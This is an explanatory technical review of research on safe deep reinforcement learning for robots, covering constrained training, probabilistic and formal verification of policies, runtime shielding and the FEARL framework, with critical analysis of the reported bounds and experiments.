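Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the penalty and the automatic collection of rules together in a journal paper and added a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari's thesis gives the details. Let p be the true violation rate and p̂ the estimate from m inputs drawn independently and uniformly from the region. Then

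$$m \ge \frac{3}{\tau^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where τ is the largest error an engineer will accept and α is the accepted chance of a larger one. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 6,360 samples. The 10,000 samples in the experiments bring the error down to about 4 points.

Marzari derives this from a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of random events is likely to stray from its expected value. The result is cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 1,060 samples. Hoeffding's inequality also covers violation rates below τ, where the thesis's version of the Chernoff bound doesn't apply.

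An error of 4 points is small compared with a rate of 76%, but it is too large to distinguish a policy that breaks a rule in 3% of the region from one that never does. When the samples contain no violations, the 3/m calculation is much more informative. Marzari acknowledges that very small rates can require an impractical number of samples, and attributes this to the difficulty of the verification problem.

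Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward depends on the current state and action, but the violation penalty also depends on the policy, which changes during training. The same action in the same state can therefore earn a different reward later. Marzari tried adding the policy's output and the current training step to the agent's observations, which restores the assumption in principle. The agent learned more slowly, so the main experiments in the thesis left out these additions.

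In those experiments, Marzari checked the best trained policies against three hand-written rules. With fixed obstacles, the average violation rate was 1.01% for CROP, 1.08% for Lagrangian PPO and 2.93% for the cost penalty. With moving obstacles, it was 0.03% for CROP, 0.16% for Lagrangian PPO and 0.10% for the cost penalty. Training with CROP took at most 30% longer than with plain PPO.

These rates are far below the 33% from 2023, but Marzari had also made the rules' input regions smaller, using information from the properties that CROP collected. So the drop doesn't show that the policies became safer, and the choice of regions may have favoured CROP. CROP's clearer advantage over Lagrangian PPO is in doing the task. In the unseen arena, it reached more than twice as many targets at a similar cost.

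Marzari also compared the two on a real TurtleBot3 in several difficult situations. The Lagrangian PPO policy tended to take the shorter path when the way ahead looked clear, and often hit the corners of obstacles. The CROP policy took a longer route around them. The comparison was a video demonstration without collision counts.

Neither the penalty nor the sampling guarantee limits what the robot does during training. Marzari considers a formal check essential before anyone deploys the finished policy.

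## Does Corsi think safer training is enough?

Corsi doesn't think safer training is enough. In his doctoral thesis, he argued that training can make violations rare but can't eliminate them, so an engineer also needs to verify the finished policy. He took the same view in his 2025 talk at Irvine, calling constrained training and formal guarantees "two complementary paths" to safer reinforcement learning.

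### Soft rules in training, hard rules before deployment

In the thesis, Corsi gives two reasons for not demanding perfect safety from training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small numerical steps and usually ends with an approximation of the best one, which isn't guaranteed to satisfy every rule. Corsi also thinks that agents should be free to break some rules but not others. For example, a racing car should normally follow the ideal line but may have to leave it to overtake, while it should never drive into an obstacle.

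Corsi calls a rule like the racing line a soft constraint and a rule like the one about obstacles a hard constraint. Training keeps the share of steps that break soft constraints under a limit. For the hard constraints, a verifier checks many finished policies after training, and the engineer deploys one that passes. Corsi compares the training rules to a mentor and the final check to a driving licence.

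The plan works only if at least one policy passes. Corsi expected that one would, as long as the candidates had already shown no violations in ordinary tests.

### Why Corsi adopted constrained training

The SOS paper argued against constrained training in early 2022. By June, Corsi and several researchers in Israel had released *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, a preprint that relied on such training.

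Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, the version presented at a conference in 2024, explain the choice. Constrained training lets an engineer set a separate limit for each rule, and the algorithm learns how heavily to weight each cost. But they also found that ordinary Lagrangian PPO was unstable and tended to reduce the cost at the expense of the task, which is much the same complaint as in the SOS paper. They kept the method and changed the weights:

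$$\alpha J_r(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k J_{C_k}(\pi), \qquad \alpha + \sum_k \lambda_k = 1, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here α is the weight on the reward and λ_k is the weight on the cost for rule k. The costs together never get more than half of the total weight, so the agent always has a strong incentive to do the task.

The rules in this study were about wasteful driving. A TurtleBot3 was not supposed to turn back and forth on the spot, turn more than 180 degrees, or turn away when the path to the target was clear. Policies trained with plain PPO broke these rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, respectively, and the constrained policies almost never did. With only the first rule active, the success rate also rose from about 87% to 95%. None of the fixed penalties tested did as well at both completing the task and following the rules.

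Corsi and colleagues then ran a verifier on 60 successful policies from each method. It proved none of the three rules for any PPO policy, but it proved them for 38, 41 and 34 of the constrained policies, respectively. For the rest, it either found a violation or ran out of time or memory.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues applied the full plan to a simulated endoscope. They chose Lagrangian PPO because it keeps PPO's strengths and updates the constraint in a simple way. They mention SOS as an alternative but didn't test it.

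The policy received the camera image as a 4-by-4 grid of brightness values and steered up, down, left or right, or kept straight. A very bright area usually means the colon wall is close. Four hard rules therefore forbade steering towards a bright edge of the image, and the training cost was the number of steps on which the endoscope touched the wall.

Corsi and colleagues verified 300 policies from each method. Three of the constrained policies obeyed all four rules everywhere, and none of the PPO policies did. A difference of three to zero could easily be chance, but the results for single rules support the claim that constrained training helped. All 300 PPO policies broke the rule against steering up, compared with 221 of the constrained ones. (For steering right, the two methods were nearly equal, at 167 and 161.)

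The three policies are safe only in the situations the rules describe. The rules treat a square as bright above 0.8 and as clear below 0.6, so none of the four covers an image with any square between those values.

### When the list of rules is incomplete

An earlier surgical study showed how a policy can behave where its training rules don't apply. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Ameya Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated robotic arm to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. Pore, Corsi and Marchesini were equal first authors. The team wrote 11 rules to keep the instrument inside a safe workspace, five for the approach and six for the lift. The arm lost reward if it left the workspace or touched an organ. Training with all the rules cut the average violation rate from 27.0% to 3.1%, and the arm exposed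 the tumour about as well as before.

The team also trained three policies on parts of the list. These averages come from the rates they report for each rule:

| Rules used in training | Violation rate on those rules | Violation rate on the omitted rules | Rate on the same omitted rules after training with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Next three | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
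| Last five | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

On the omitted rules, each policy was roughly as unsafe as one trained with no rules at all. On some of them it was much worse. The policy trained on the middle three rules broke one of the sideways limits for the lift in 100% of its region, compared with 11.3% for the policy trained without rules. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for a restriction in one direction by moving dangerously in another. They tested only one policy per subset, so individual figures could be flukes. (They also write that the policies never broke the rules used in their training, but their own results include exceptions of 14.3% and 1.6%.)

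The final check exposed these problems because Pore and colleagues had all 11 rules to check against. If nobody had thought of the omitted rules, the policy trained on the first three would have passed with a perfect score. CROP can add rules automatically, but only for dangers the agent has already run into.

### From picking a safe policy to shielding an unsafe one

Corsi's plan to select a fully safe policy proved difficult to carry out at Irvine. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, the best five had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. They report that none of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe everywhere.

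They therefore added a shield, a component that checks the policy's action at run time and replaces it if it is unsafe. A shield that checked every step prevented all collisions in the simpler task. It changed only 5 to 11% of the actions but increased computing time 31 to 40 times. Verification-guided shielding skips many of these checks. Before deployment, a program finds the regions of the input space where the policy obeys the rules, and the shield runs only outside them. This cut the increase to between 13 and 22 times.

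The program that finds the regions is ε-ProVe, which Corsi had developed with Marzari and others in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). It draws n random inputs from a box and accepts the box as safe if the policy obeys the rules at all of them. If the results are mixed, it can cut the box into smaller ones and try again. A box in which the policy breaks the rules at more than a share ρ of the points passes this test with a probability below (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To be confident with probability δ that none of m accepted boxes is that bad, ε-ProVe needs

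$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(1 - \delta^{1/m}\right)}{\ln(1-\rho)}$$

A few violations can therefore remain in the accepted regions. In the simpler task, Corsi and colleagues removed this uncertainty by running Marabou, a formal verifier, on every accepted box, which took about two hours per policy. They skipped that step for mapless navigation to save time.

### FEARL: verifying only the part that acts

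In June 2025, Corsi joined a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, on controlling robots with foundation models. These are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. Corsi wrote at the time that such models "cannot simply be treated as black boxes", but they are far too large for existing verifiers.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, get around this by verifying only a small network that makes the final decision. Their framework, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), works like this:

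1. A foundation model, the Controller, processes the camera image and the instruction. It outputs a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
2. A network with two layers of 32 units, the Safety module, receives this vector and the readings from the safety sensors, and chooses the action.
3. Before deployment, ε-ProVe looks for regions of the Safety module's inputs where it obeys the rules.
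4. At run time, a shield checks the action only when the input lies outside those regions.

In the indoor task, for example, the safety sensors provide 11 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner. If the three leftmost readings are all below 0.2 metres, the robot must not turn left or go forward. This rule has to hold for every possible context vector. If the Controller misclassifies a wall as a doorway, its vector will be misleading but still within the range that ε-ProVe samples.

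Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in three simulated domains. In Playground, a disc moves around a square to reach a coloured target. Indoors, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot drives to the area named in an instruction. Outdoors, a four-legged Unitree GO2 walks to a target. They ran the indoor task with their own controller and with SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and language into robot actions.

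| Domain | Certified volume | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, own controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation in these tests, usually with little loss of task success. The exception was SmolVLA, which lost almost 12 points of success although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. SmolVLA also had a larger certified volume than the other indoor controller, which lost less than 2 points, so a large certified volume doesn't ensure that the shield will preserve task success.

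The certified volumes are also less impressive than they look. Outdoors, the rules apply only when the robot is within 2 metres of an edge and roughly facing towards or away from it. These cases make up 25% of all combinations of position and heading, and no action is forbidden in the other 75%. If the 82.7% refers to the whole input space, as the paper's definitions imply, ε-ProVe may have certified as little as 31% of the part where the rules apply. Indoors, the rules apply in only about 1% of the input space.

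### What the bound guarantees

Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the shielded robot breaks the rules:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \times \text{peak visit density} \times \text{certified volume}$$

ρ is the largest share of the certified region that may still contain violations, at the confidence level chosen for ε-ProVe. The peak visit density compares how often the robot meets its most common inputs with how often it would meet them if all inputs were equally likely.

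Suppose ρ is 0.001 and the certified volume is 0.9. If the robot visits all inputs equally, the density is 1 and the limit is 0.0009, or about one violation in 1,100 steps. If the density is 100, the limit rises to 0.09, or about one in 11. As with the violation rate, a small volume of violations can still lead to frequent failures.

Real densities are probably much higher than 100. The Safety module has 23 inputs in the indoor task with the team's own controller. If the robot uses only half the range of eight of those inputs, the peak density is at least 2⁸, or 256. With the paper's settings for that task (ρ = 0.005 and a certified volume of 0.789), the limit passes 100% at a density of about 254, so it no longer rules anything out. Corsi and colleagues don't estimate the density for any of their robots.

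A similar bound on the reward lost to shielding is even looser. For the same task, which has 500-step episodes, it allows a loss of about 105 points at a density of 1, although reaching the goal earns only 1 point. The test results are therefore much better evidence that FEARL works in these environments than the bounds are.

### The test on a physical robot

The team also ran a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch 2 robot, without retraining it, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot reached its target in 11 of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, it had the same success rate but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%). The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in the simulations.

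The 18 episodes without a collision are encouraging evidence that the shield works on real hardware, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15% (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the input space for this robot, but with only 100 samples per box, compared with 3,500 in the simulations. Corsi and colleagues give the guarantee as at most 0.5% violations with 97.6% confidence. According to the published formula for ε-ProVe, that would take about 745 samples even if there were only one box. With 100 samples, a box where the policy breaks the rules at 0.5% of the points would pass about 61% of the time.

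### Hazards outside the safety sensors

FEARL can enforce a rule only if the safety sensors measure what the rule is about. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. The Controller might recognise the glass, but the rule can't be written in terms of lidar readings.

The sensors can also miss physical obstacles. The Stretch's lidar scans a single flat plane, so it can miss a tabletop above the plane or a low object beneath it. When a beam returns no valid reading, the software records 3 metres, the same value it uses for open space. Averaging over neighbouring beams and recent scans makes this error less common, but a surface that consistently fails to reflect the beam would look like a clear path. Outdoors, the safety readings give only the robot's position and heading, and the rules cover only the edges of the area, so no rule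 would stop the robot from walking into a person.

The rules can also contradict each other. In the indoor task, the robot may not turn left or go forward when an obstacle is close on its left, and may not turn right or go forward when one is close on its right. If the readings on both sides are below 0.2 metres, the rules forbid all three of the robot's actions, leaving the shield with no safe action.

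Corsi and colleagues want to extend FEARL to rules about the meaning of a scene and rules that cover several steps. They also suggest training the policy on the unsafe inputs that verification finds, so that the shield has less to correct.
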